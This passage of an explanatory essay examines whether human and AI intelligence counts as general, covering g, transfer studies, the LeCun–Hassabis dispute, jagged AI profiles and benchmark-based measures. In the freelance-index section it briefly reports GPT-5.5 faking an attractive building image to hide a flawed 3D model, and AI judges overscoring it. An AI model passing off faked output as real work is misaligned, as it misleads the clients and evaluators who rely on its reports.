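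*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) provides some direct evidence for this kind of growth. It tested 566 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about 18 months apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. The result fits the model, but the study covers only two abilities over a short period, long after early childhood.

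Overlapping processes could also produce the correlations. Godfrey Thomson, who disputed Spearman's theory for decades, made this point with dice, as *A gaggle of g's* recounts. Suppose the score on each of three tests is the total of six dice, from a set of nine labelled A to I. The first test uses A to F, the second uses A, B, C, G, H and I, and the third uses D to I. Any two tests share three of their six dice, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A single general factor, on which every test has a loading of 0.71, fits these correlations perfectly, even though no die contributes to all three tests.

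In Kovacs and Conway's version, the most widely shared processes are those that keep attention on a task. If these work badly, they limit a person's performance on almost any test, however good her vocabulary or spatial sense, but her scores depend more on her separate abilities when they work well. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high ones. Van der Maas and colleagues suspect that all three explanations are partly right.

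### A pattern across people

Whichever explanation is correct, g describes differences between people and isn't a part of anyone's mind. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults the same nine tasks on about 100 different days. Scores showed a general factor across people, but one person's good and bad days were much less general across tasks. Once the researchers removed the effects of practice, a person's good days for comparing symbols quickly were not, on average, her good days for memory. For almost every task, using the correlations between people to predict someone's daily ups and downs was no more accurate than guessing her average.

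g can't be used to determine whether a person's intelligence is general, because it depends on differences between people's scores. If everyone had exactly the same abilities as you, scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations and no g, but you could still do and learn just as much as before.

A strong general factor can also exist among narrow systems. If we ran a hundred copies of a chess program on computers of different speeds and tested them on openings, endgames and attacks on the king, the copies on faster computers would tend to do better on all three tests. Their scores would therefore have a general factor, even though none of the copies could do anything except play chess.

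A common cause would be more relevant if researchers could show that it was a capacity for all kinds of learning. But correlations between scores wouldn't be enough, and van der Maas and colleagues warn against inferring a single intelligence module in the brain from a single factor in the scores.

### High and low points in one person

The correlations also allow a person's abilities to be quite uneven. Robert Heaton and colleagues collected results from 1,189 neurologically normal adults who had each taken at least 25 tests. They called a score impaired if it was more than one standard deviation below the average for people of the same age, sex, race and education. About 16% of people score that low on any one test, but 87% of these adults had at least one impaired score and 34% had five or more. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, which about 2% of people fall below on any one test,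 28% still had at least one.

If the tests had been unrelated, about 99% of people would have scored below the first cutoff on at least one of the 25 tests. The positive correlations between tests reduce that share, but not by much. Highly educated people also get low scores. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* (2021) used a shorter set of tests and counted the lowest 16% of scores as low. It found at least one low score in 49% of people with 12 years of education and 36% of those with 16 or more.

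These figures compare people with others, so they don't directly measure the spread within one person. In 2003, David Schretlen and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest of each healthy adult's 32 scores. It ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 standard deviations and was more than three for two thirds of the participants. Someone with a gap of three could do better than 93% of people on one test and worse than 93% on another. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* (2023) found that none of 327 healthy adults had an abnormally lopsided spread of scores around their own average, so the typical person doesn't have a single great talent or weakness that stands apart from everything else.

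Some of this unevenness is noise, since anyone can lose concentration during one of 25 tests. The scores also rank people against each other. Someone who remembers fewer words from a list than 93% of people still remembers some of them, and would have no trouble with a shopping list if she wrote it down.

Savants have much more uneven abilities. Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who could read, write and communicate in at least 15 languages but couldn't look after himself and had trouble finding his way around. He quickly picked up Berber when the researchers taught it to him, so his gift was more than a store of phrases. It transferred well, but only from one language to another.

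Other people lack one specific ability. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote celebrated books but had trouble recognising faces, even those of people he knew well. Henry Molaison, long known to researchers as H.M., lost almost all ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Over three days, Brenda Milner taught him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily, but he never remembered the previous days' practice.

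### Does learning one thing help with another?

A person with an uneven profile could still be general if her strengths helped her with new tasks. Many teachers once believed that Latin and geometry trained the whole mind. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of claim by having people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. They got much better at it, but improved less than half as much with other shapes of the same size. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only where two tasks have *identical elements*. Learning to add helps with multiplication, for example, because long multiplication includes addition.

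Charles Judd thought that people could also transfer a principle. In an experiment he described in 1908, he explained refraction to one group of boys but not to another, then had both groups throw darts at a target under twelve inches of water, which bends light and makes the target appear somewhere else. At first, the explanation made no difference, because every boy had to practise the throw. When Judd reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. He published few details, and a 1941 repetition with air rifles found a smaller advantage. The theory of identical elements could accommodate these results by counting the principle as an element, but it would then predict little until someone specified which elements two tasks share.

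Practice can produce an impressive skill that hardly transfers to other tasks if they share no principle with the one practised. William Chase had found that chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board when the pieces are in random positions. He later worked with Anders Ericsson and Steve Faloon on memory for digits. A student known as S.F. could repeat about seven digits at first, which is normal, and 79 after about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers tested him on letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

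People can also fail to use a solution they already know. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Others had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About 30% of them solved the problem without a hint, and about 75% had solved it after the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

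Most of the students could therefore apply the general's solution to the doctor's problem, but fewer than half of those had noticed without a hint that it was relevant. A tester who gave no hint would have underestimated what they could do with the story. But in ordinary life nobody gives the hint, and noticing the similarity is part of transfer.

Large trials of brain training have mostly found little improvement beyond the practised tasks. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people practised computer exercises for six weeks. They improved on every exercise, but the gains didn't carry over to other tests, even closely related ones. In ACTIVE, an American trial of 2,832 older adults, groups trained in memory, reasoning or processing speed each improved mainly at what they had practised. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of 87 publications on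 working-memory training. The training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gain in reasoning or school skills when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

School may be the exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But school teaches many subjects over many years, so the gain could come from many separate skills that help on IQ tests.

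### What the transfer experiments leave out

Most of these experiments measure how much a few hours of extra practice help, by comparing people who had the practice with people who didn't. Both groups have already spent decades learning, so they can read the instructions, count, use a mouse and guess what an experimenter wants. Because this earlier learning helps both groups equally, the comparison doesn't measure how much it contributes. The results are therefore weaker evidence against a definition of general intelligence that requires transfer than they appear.

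In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a simple video game with ladders, spikes and a key. They redesigned the graphics so that nothing looked like what it was, without changing the underlying game. People finished the original in about two minutes, but disguising the objects could raise this to more than 20. The players had not been trained for the original game. Their knowledge of ladders and keys transferred to it so easily that they probably didn't notice using it.

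A person whose old skills don't carry over to a new task may still be able to learn that task. S.F.'s skill with digits didn't help him with letters, but nothing suggests that he couldn't have learned a method for letters too. Most people could learn to estimate areas, throw darts into water and remember race times, even if none of these skills helped with the others. They would then have a general ability to learn, along with many narrow skills.

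This defence has a limit, because if each new skill took another 230 hours, a person would run out of time long before mastering much and could never handle an urgent problem of a new kind. Human generality therefore depends on transfer from language, reading and a rough understanding of how things work, which shorten nearly all later learning. Laboratory experiments tend to leave out this kind of transfer. Generality doesn't require that practising one puzzle make people better at another.

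### Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks even this broad ability to learn is too limited to call general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”* reports a podcast in which he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

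In a 2026 paper that proposes judging AI by how fast it adapts, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues say that people call human beings general for two reasons. An educated adult can already do many different things, and human beings can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because both measure breadth by the tasks that people happen to do. In their view, evolution made us good at a small range of tasks that mattered for survival, and we don't notice the tasks outside that range.

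Hassabis replied that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described human brains as approximating Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. If he meant only that people with enough patience and paper can carry out any procedure they are taught, he was right. But a 1985 home computer with unlimited extra memory could do the same, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

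If he meant that a brain could discover any computable pattern from examples, the claim is false of every computer program and therefore of any brain that works like one. For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of zeros and ones, there is a series in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can produce this series, but the program will get every digit wrong, however many examples it is given.

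Goldfeder and colleagues reply instead that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant. With the resources people actually have, they can handle only an infinitesimal share of all possible problems. This is certainly true. For example, suppose a rule takes 20 yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of facts, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A typical rule has no pattern, so the only way to learn it is to memorise about a million separate answers.

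But failing to learn such rules doesn't seem to show a lack of intelligence, because there is nothing in them to understand. The standard also excludes every finite mind, however capable, so it can't be used to compare people with pigeons or machines. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is loose enough to include an old home computer.

A more useful standard would compare how much different creatures can learn in a realistic time. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. People have learned to build both and many other structures. Reading is a good test of the claim that we adapt only to tasks that mattered in our evolution. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people never learned it, so evolution can't have prepared us for it specifically. Yet most children can now learn to read. Goldfeder and colleagues could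 answer that reading relies on eyesight and language, which did evolve. That is probably true, but transfer means using existing abilities for a new task.

Their example of echolocation, which they say people can't do at a high level, is also less clear than it looks. No person can match a bat, but in 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues taught 12 blind and 14 sighted people to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Both groups improved over ten weeks.

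The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn an enormous range of things. They also say their own definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they don't want to call it general. LeCun sees intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Capability definitions describe this same ability, and LeCun disputes only whether its range in people is wide enough for the word "general".

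### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

One argument that human abilities are narrow uses chess as its example. LeCun said on the podcast that “we suck” at chess because we don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards. Writing a program that beats him is no longer hard. They infer that people can't adapt to chess at a high level, and that chess is one of many such tasks.

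The facts are right, but they are about how well people play, not how many things they can learn. Carlsen learned chess, as hundreds of millions of people have, with a brain that had no chance to evolve for it. On the usual rating scale, a new player might be rated 800, Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are listed at around 3600. The lists for people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but on these numbers human learning covers about three quarters of the distance from a new player to the best program.

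Goldfeder and colleagues could reasonably say that an ability to learn everything badly isn't worth much, and that an account of generality should require some level of success. But the required level can't be that of the best specialist, because then building a better chess program would make every person less general. A limit on how well someone can learn a task matters when it stops them from doing what the task is for. A surgeon who can learn only to a beginner's standard hasn't learned surgery in any useful sense, but an ordinary club player can play a real game of chess and enjoy it.

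Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747. These inventions are good evidence that humanity as a whole has broad abilities, but they are a poor guide to how general any one person is. Chess took centuries to reach its modern form, and no single engineer could have designed every part of a 747. Such achievements are possible because people can combine what they learn by teaching one another and writing things down.

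### Do human gaps excuse a machine's gaps?

Defenders of current AI systems often point to how uneven human abilities are. Chen and colleagues, for example, begin their case for language models by noting that no individual is competent at everything.

1. People have general intelligence.
2. People's abilities are uneven.
3. So a general intelligence can have uneven abilities.
4. So the unevenness of a machine's abilities doesn't, by itself, show that it lacks general intelligence.

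The argument is valid, and the figures from test batteries leave little doubt about the second step. LeCun would reject the first step. Anyone who accepts it can't deny that a machine is generally intelligent merely because there is something it can't do, particularly if some people can't do it either. Sacks, for example, was generally intelligent despite his trouble with faces.

However, the argument only removes an objection to calling a machine general. The same four steps apply to Deep Blue, whose abilities were extremely uneven, since it played superb chess and did nothing else. Anyone who claims that a machine is general still needs evidence of breadth or transfer.

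The argument also leaves open how much unevenness is too much. Human test scores compare people with other people, so they can make human unevenness look more like a machine's than it is. A healthy adult in the lowest 5% for arithmetic can usually still work out her change in a shop. When a machine fails at something nearly everyone can do, that is a different kind of gap, which a percentile can't measure. For a fair comparison, testers would have to give people and machines the same tasks and record what each could do.

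Anyone comparing a machine with humans would also have to decide which people to compare it with. If the machine had to match the best human at every task, it would have to meet a standard that no person has ever met. If it only had to match the weakest person at each task, it could pass with a combination of deficits that no single person has.

The cause of a gap in ability may matter even more than its size. Most people who can't speak Hungarian or repair a boiler could learn to, so these gaps are little evidence of how general people are. Testers can check whether a machine's gap is of this kind by teaching it the missing skill and then trying it on new examples. A gap in the ability to learn is much more serious, because it prevents the system from closing its other gaps. Molaison, who developed such a gap in 1953, could still talk, reason and do most of what he had learned before. He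 therefore lost little of his general intelligence on a performance definition, but a great deal on one based on learning, although he could still acquire new skills with his hands.

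## Can a profile of abilities unlike any human's count as general?

Molaison's profile was rare, but other people have had similar ones. Leading AI systems produce results that few experts could match, but they also make mistakes that most people would notice. Researchers call such a profile *jagged* because it has very high and very low points, and the low points are often tasks that people find easy. If generality is breadth, a system might have it without sharing our strengths and weaknesses.

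### The leading models in late 2026

AI models are strongest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of problems, which The Yale Review describes as ranging from undergraduate to research level. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* reports that models had reached 94% on it by September 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into indexes. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

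Models do much worse at paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge how often each AI system's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

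The index that gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% compares it with a different specialist for each project, so the score doesn't mean that it has less than half the abilities of a person. An architect would probably fail at most of the audio work. Epoch AI made a somewhat fairer comparison by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

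Easy tasks that the newest models fail are harder to document, because many well-known examples, such as miscounting chess pieces, come from older models. Demis Hassabis said in April 2026 that models don't keep learning from experience, lose track of information in long conversations, and still make basic logical mistakes (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*).

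In one of the freelance projects, an architecture job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model was flawed. AI judges also scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high. According to The Decoder, the index's developers blame this on the judges' poor command of the professional software needed to open and inspect the files. Most people couldn't design the building either, but many could learn to open the file and see that it didn't match the picture.

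When some users were saying that GPT-5.3 was AGI, Todd replied in *Do we already have AGI?* that the AI of the time was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all people at others. He called it "impressively general, but not yet AGI", which treats generality as a matter of degree and AGI as a threshold.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect profiles like these. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what it does or in how it does it. Language models differ from brains in structure and history, so they are likely to succeed and fail at different tasks than we do.

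Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of *savant systems*, which surpass people in at least one area and fall well short of them in others. Schneider contrasts these with "strict AGI", which would behave just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots would have to lose some of their abilities to meet that standard. AI could therefore become extremely powerful without going through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning might not notice.

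Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works for a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. If someone divided thinking into kinds of task, weighted each kind and calculated that a system's general intelligence is 3.56, someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Humans, too, do badly in most environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space.

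They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task, or a few, isn't evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to a machine, but nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. They also conclude that an outstanding score on one test, such as an IQ test, isn't evidence that a system has broad abilities.

The first conclusion is slightly too strong. One failure can't settle whether a system is general, but it can be some evidence, especially if many other tasks require the same ability. A person who is fooled by an optical illusion can still do her job, but one who can't follow a three-step plan will have trouble almost everywhere.

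### Could any result show that a system isn't general?

Evidence can still count against the generality of a strange intelligence, even if neither failures nor successes are decisive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning applies only to single tasks and small ranges of tasks. They accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A system that failed at most kinds of task would be narrow too.

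Some comparisons between systems don't require a single scale. Suppose one system scores 90, 80 and 70 on three kinds of task, and another scores 30, 20 and 70. The first system ranks at least as high whatever the weights, because it is never worse. If the scores were 90, 20 and 70 against 30, 80 and 70, the ranking would depend on how much the first two kinds of task counted. Many comparisons therefore still hold without a single scale, and only the others depend on a choice of weights. Someone still has to choose the list of tasks, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is at least as good as another in every possible environment and better in some.

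The view lacks a threshold for generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a general intelligence must achieve a "broad enough" range of goals, and how broad that is depends on which goals and environments interest us. Without specifying these, nobody can test whether Fable 5.2 is general. But a few weeks of work would be a good test of the claim that it can do everything an office assistant does at a computer.

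A profile unlike any human's can therefore count as general, but its weaknesses still matter. A system that can't plan a week's work is that much less broad, however unfamiliar its way of thinking is.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues instead use the human profile as their standard. Their ten areas of ability come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of results from mental tests. Each area is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

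| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models. The definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders could give it different scores.

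GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's record adds nothing to the total. This cap makes sense if the aim is to measure how close a system is to a well-educated adult, but the score can't measure what is most unusual about current models.

The table also allows a small test of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 66% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 35%. Changing the weights can't put GPT-4 ahead, though, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every area.

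Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, two of them defend the definition mainly as a way to make AGI forecasts comparable.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A total allows high scores to offset low ones. Suppose four systems take tests in ten areas, each marked out of 100.

| System | Scores | Average | Minimum |
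|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60 in all ten | 60 | 60 |
| Peaked | 100 in six, 0 in four | 60 | 0 |
| One gap | 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 |
| Weak | 10 in all ten | 10 | 10 |

The Even and Peaked profiles have the same average score, although Peaked is useless in four areas. Ranking profiles by their lowest score puts Even above Peaked, but it also puts Weak above One gap, which is absurd for most purposes.

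The better rule depends on how real tasks combine abilities. Suppose each task needs two of the ten areas, every pair is equally common, and a score of 50 in both is enough. Even can do all the tasks. Peaked can do only the third that need two of its six strong areas (15 of 45 pairs), and One gap can do 80%. If each task needs three areas, Peaked's share falls to a sixth and One gap's to 70%. A zero rules out a larger share of tasks when each task requires more abilities. But if tasks require a score of 80, Even can't do any of them, and Peaked looks much better.

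Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the average and the minimum. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The s's are the scores in the n areas. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches −∞, only the lowest score matters. For scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when p is 1, 30 as p approaches 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%.

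The new figures are less objective than they look. A zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks. With p at 0, GPT-5 then scores 16%. With a thousandth instead, it would score about 31%, although nobody could notice the difference between a millionth and a thousandth in the model's memory. He also cites GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 as support for the 24%, but there is no reason for percentages on such different scales to match.

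Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a total of 100%, which a system reaches only with full marks in every area, so Aguilera Briones is right that a jagged system fails. The average only measures progress towards that standard. Healthy adults usually have some low scores, so many well-educated people would probably fall short of it too.

### Legg's Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, also sets a minimum that every ability has to reach. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of “minimal AGI”* describes his three stages. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

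Legg proposes a two-part test for general intelligence. The system must first succeed at a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for a weak point, with access to every detail of the system. If they find none, the system passes.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only the level of a median human on *most* cognitive tasks, so a general system could still be weak at some. Hassabis sets a much stricter standard in an interview transcribed by Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. He asks for all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and adds the physical skills of athletes, a combination no individual has ever had.

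Legg's standard is closer to what one person can do, but most of us would still fail his search for weak points. Months of testing would turn up many tasks that a given person does unusually badly, and Sacks would have failed if asked to recognize his friends in photographs. So the test can't establish what general intelligence requires. It is a good way to check the more specific claim that a machine can do *everything* people typically do, because one clear counterexample would refute it.

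Legg and the defenders of strange intelligence can therefore both be right about the same system. One that plans, writes and learns well but can't read a clock face isn't Minimal AGI, although it may still be very general. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg thought in September 2026 that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that two months later he raised his estimated chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to a provisional 65%.

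### When does a weak ability hold back the others?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. The comparison suits memory storage better than hearing. An engine uses all its main parts on every journey, but a system that can't hear may still prove theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, because users would have to teach it the same things in every conversation.

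Developers can sometimes use a model's strengths to work around its weaknesses. Models that can't store new memories can reread large amounts of text before each answer, and models that recall facts incorrectly can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and the researchers expect it to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated information.

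The warning is reasonable about cost and reliability, but a workaround isn't always an illusion. Someone who forgets appointments but always arrives on time thanks to a diary is punctual. It matters how wide a range of tasks the workaround can handle. Saving earlier reasoning and summarising long histories was enough for GPT-6 Astra to nearly complete ARC-AGI-3, with games lasting hundreds of moves. The same method may not be enough for a year in a job, where a new employee gradually learns whom to ask and which mistakes to avoid.

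It also matters who has to create the workaround. A system that keeps useful notes on any new job by itself loses little breadth because of its poor memory, but if engineers have to build a separate database for every job, the system is broad only across the jobs for which they have built one.

### Measuring jaggedness

The researcher who led the work on *Levels of AGI* has proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a model with people on each task:

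$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

Here x is the model's score on task i, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. z is the number of standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the spread of the z's across all N tasks.

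They illustrate the calculation with two Gemini models and two benchmarks, a mathematics contest called AIME and the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | z on AIME | z on ARC-AGI-1 | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to characterise a model.

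The example also shows how much J depends on which people the models are compared with. Those who take AIME are strong mathematics students, while ordinary adults solved the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one, although neither model had changed.

A low J doesn't mean that a system is general. A program that performed equally on every task would have a J of 0, whether it performed well or badly. Morris and colleagues therefore treat jaggedness as a supplement to the general level of a system's abilities, which they call its floor. They point out that a system's strengths could transform some industries long before its floor reached human level. They also suggest that jagged systems may be more likely to complement human workers, who would handle what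 the systems do badly, whereas a system with even abilities could replace workers quite suddenly once it became cheap enough.

### Is there a general factor in AI scores?

According to The Yale Review, people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but this isn't true of AI. Statistical studies seem to contradict this. In these studies, researchers analyze AI models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyze people's scores on mental tests, to see whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

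Language models that score well on one test generally score well on others. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models and found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in their scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, though some tests of similar content were correlated beyond what that factor explained. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40% to 60% as typical of people.

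These results are compatible with jagged profiles. Like g in people, the factor depends on differences between individual scores, in this case the models' scores, so it can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, such as an inability to store long-term memories. The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strength of its factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

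The general factor might reflect a shared capacity that helps with every task, but differences in size and training could also produce it. If bigger models stored more separate facts about law, chemistry and programming, they would do better on all three. The scores would then have a strong general factor even if learning law never helped any model with chemistry. In an earlier analysis of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest of these, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters.

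Krakauer tested a related explanation, that newer models are better at everything. He calculated how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date, and analysed only these differences. The factor still accounted for 77% of the variation, so progress over time can't be the whole explanation. But differences in model size and shared training data could still explain the factor, because companies often release large and small models in the same month, and nearly all of them train on much of the same text.

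Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened as companies introduced models trained to reason at length. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four from late 2024 onwards. This might mean models are becoming more specialised, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it. When he analysed all the models together on the same four benchmarks, the factor still accounted for over 90% of the variation.

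Ilić and Gignac prefer to say their factor measures achievement, meaning what a model has already acquired, rather than intelligence. They found little evidence of a separate ability to reason about new problems. Measuring achievement fits the performance definition well, but someone who thinks generality requires transfer will want to know how the models acquired their abilities.

Researchers can test for transfer more directly in models than in people. They could give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another copy the same amount of training on unrelated text, then test both on planning, law and unfamiliar games. If the first copy did better, what it learned from mathematics would have transferred. Even strong correlations between test scores across finished models can't establish this.

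## Is generality being redefined to fit what current systems do?

People can call a system general without evidence that its abilities transfer. In September 2026, the head of the chip maker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI was here. Critics accuse people who make such claims of redefining the term to suit current systems, while sceptics are accused of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Both sides are thus accused of letting a system's results decide which tasks count.

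### Choosing the tasks after seeing the results

Suppose testers list 40 office tasks and require a program to succeed at 32 of them, or 80%, to count as a general office assistant. A new program succeeds at 12, so it fails. Its maker then declares that only 15 of the tasks are core office work. These 15 include all 12 successes, so the program now scores 12 out of 15, or 80%, and passes.

The original claim was testable, and it turned out to be false. But if a system's maker may choose the tasks after seeing the results, calling the system general means only that it does well at the tasks it does well at. Almost any program qualifies by that standard. A pocket calculator is general over arithmetic, and a thermostat is general over keeping rooms warm.

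Why the maker chose the tasks matters more than when it chose them. It might have a survey showing that offices really do spend their time on those 15 tasks, and so would have picked the same ones even if the program had failed at them. A maker could also publish a list in advance that it already knew would suit its product. Fixing the tasks early is still useful because the results are then less likely to influence the choice, and other people can check that they didn't.

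### Crossing off whatever a machine can do

Now suppose a better program succeeds at 36 of the 40 tasks. A sceptic says those 36 evidently never required general ability and crosses them off, leaving four tasks and a score of zero. The next version succeeds at three of the four, so the sceptic crosses those off too, and the score stays at zero. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

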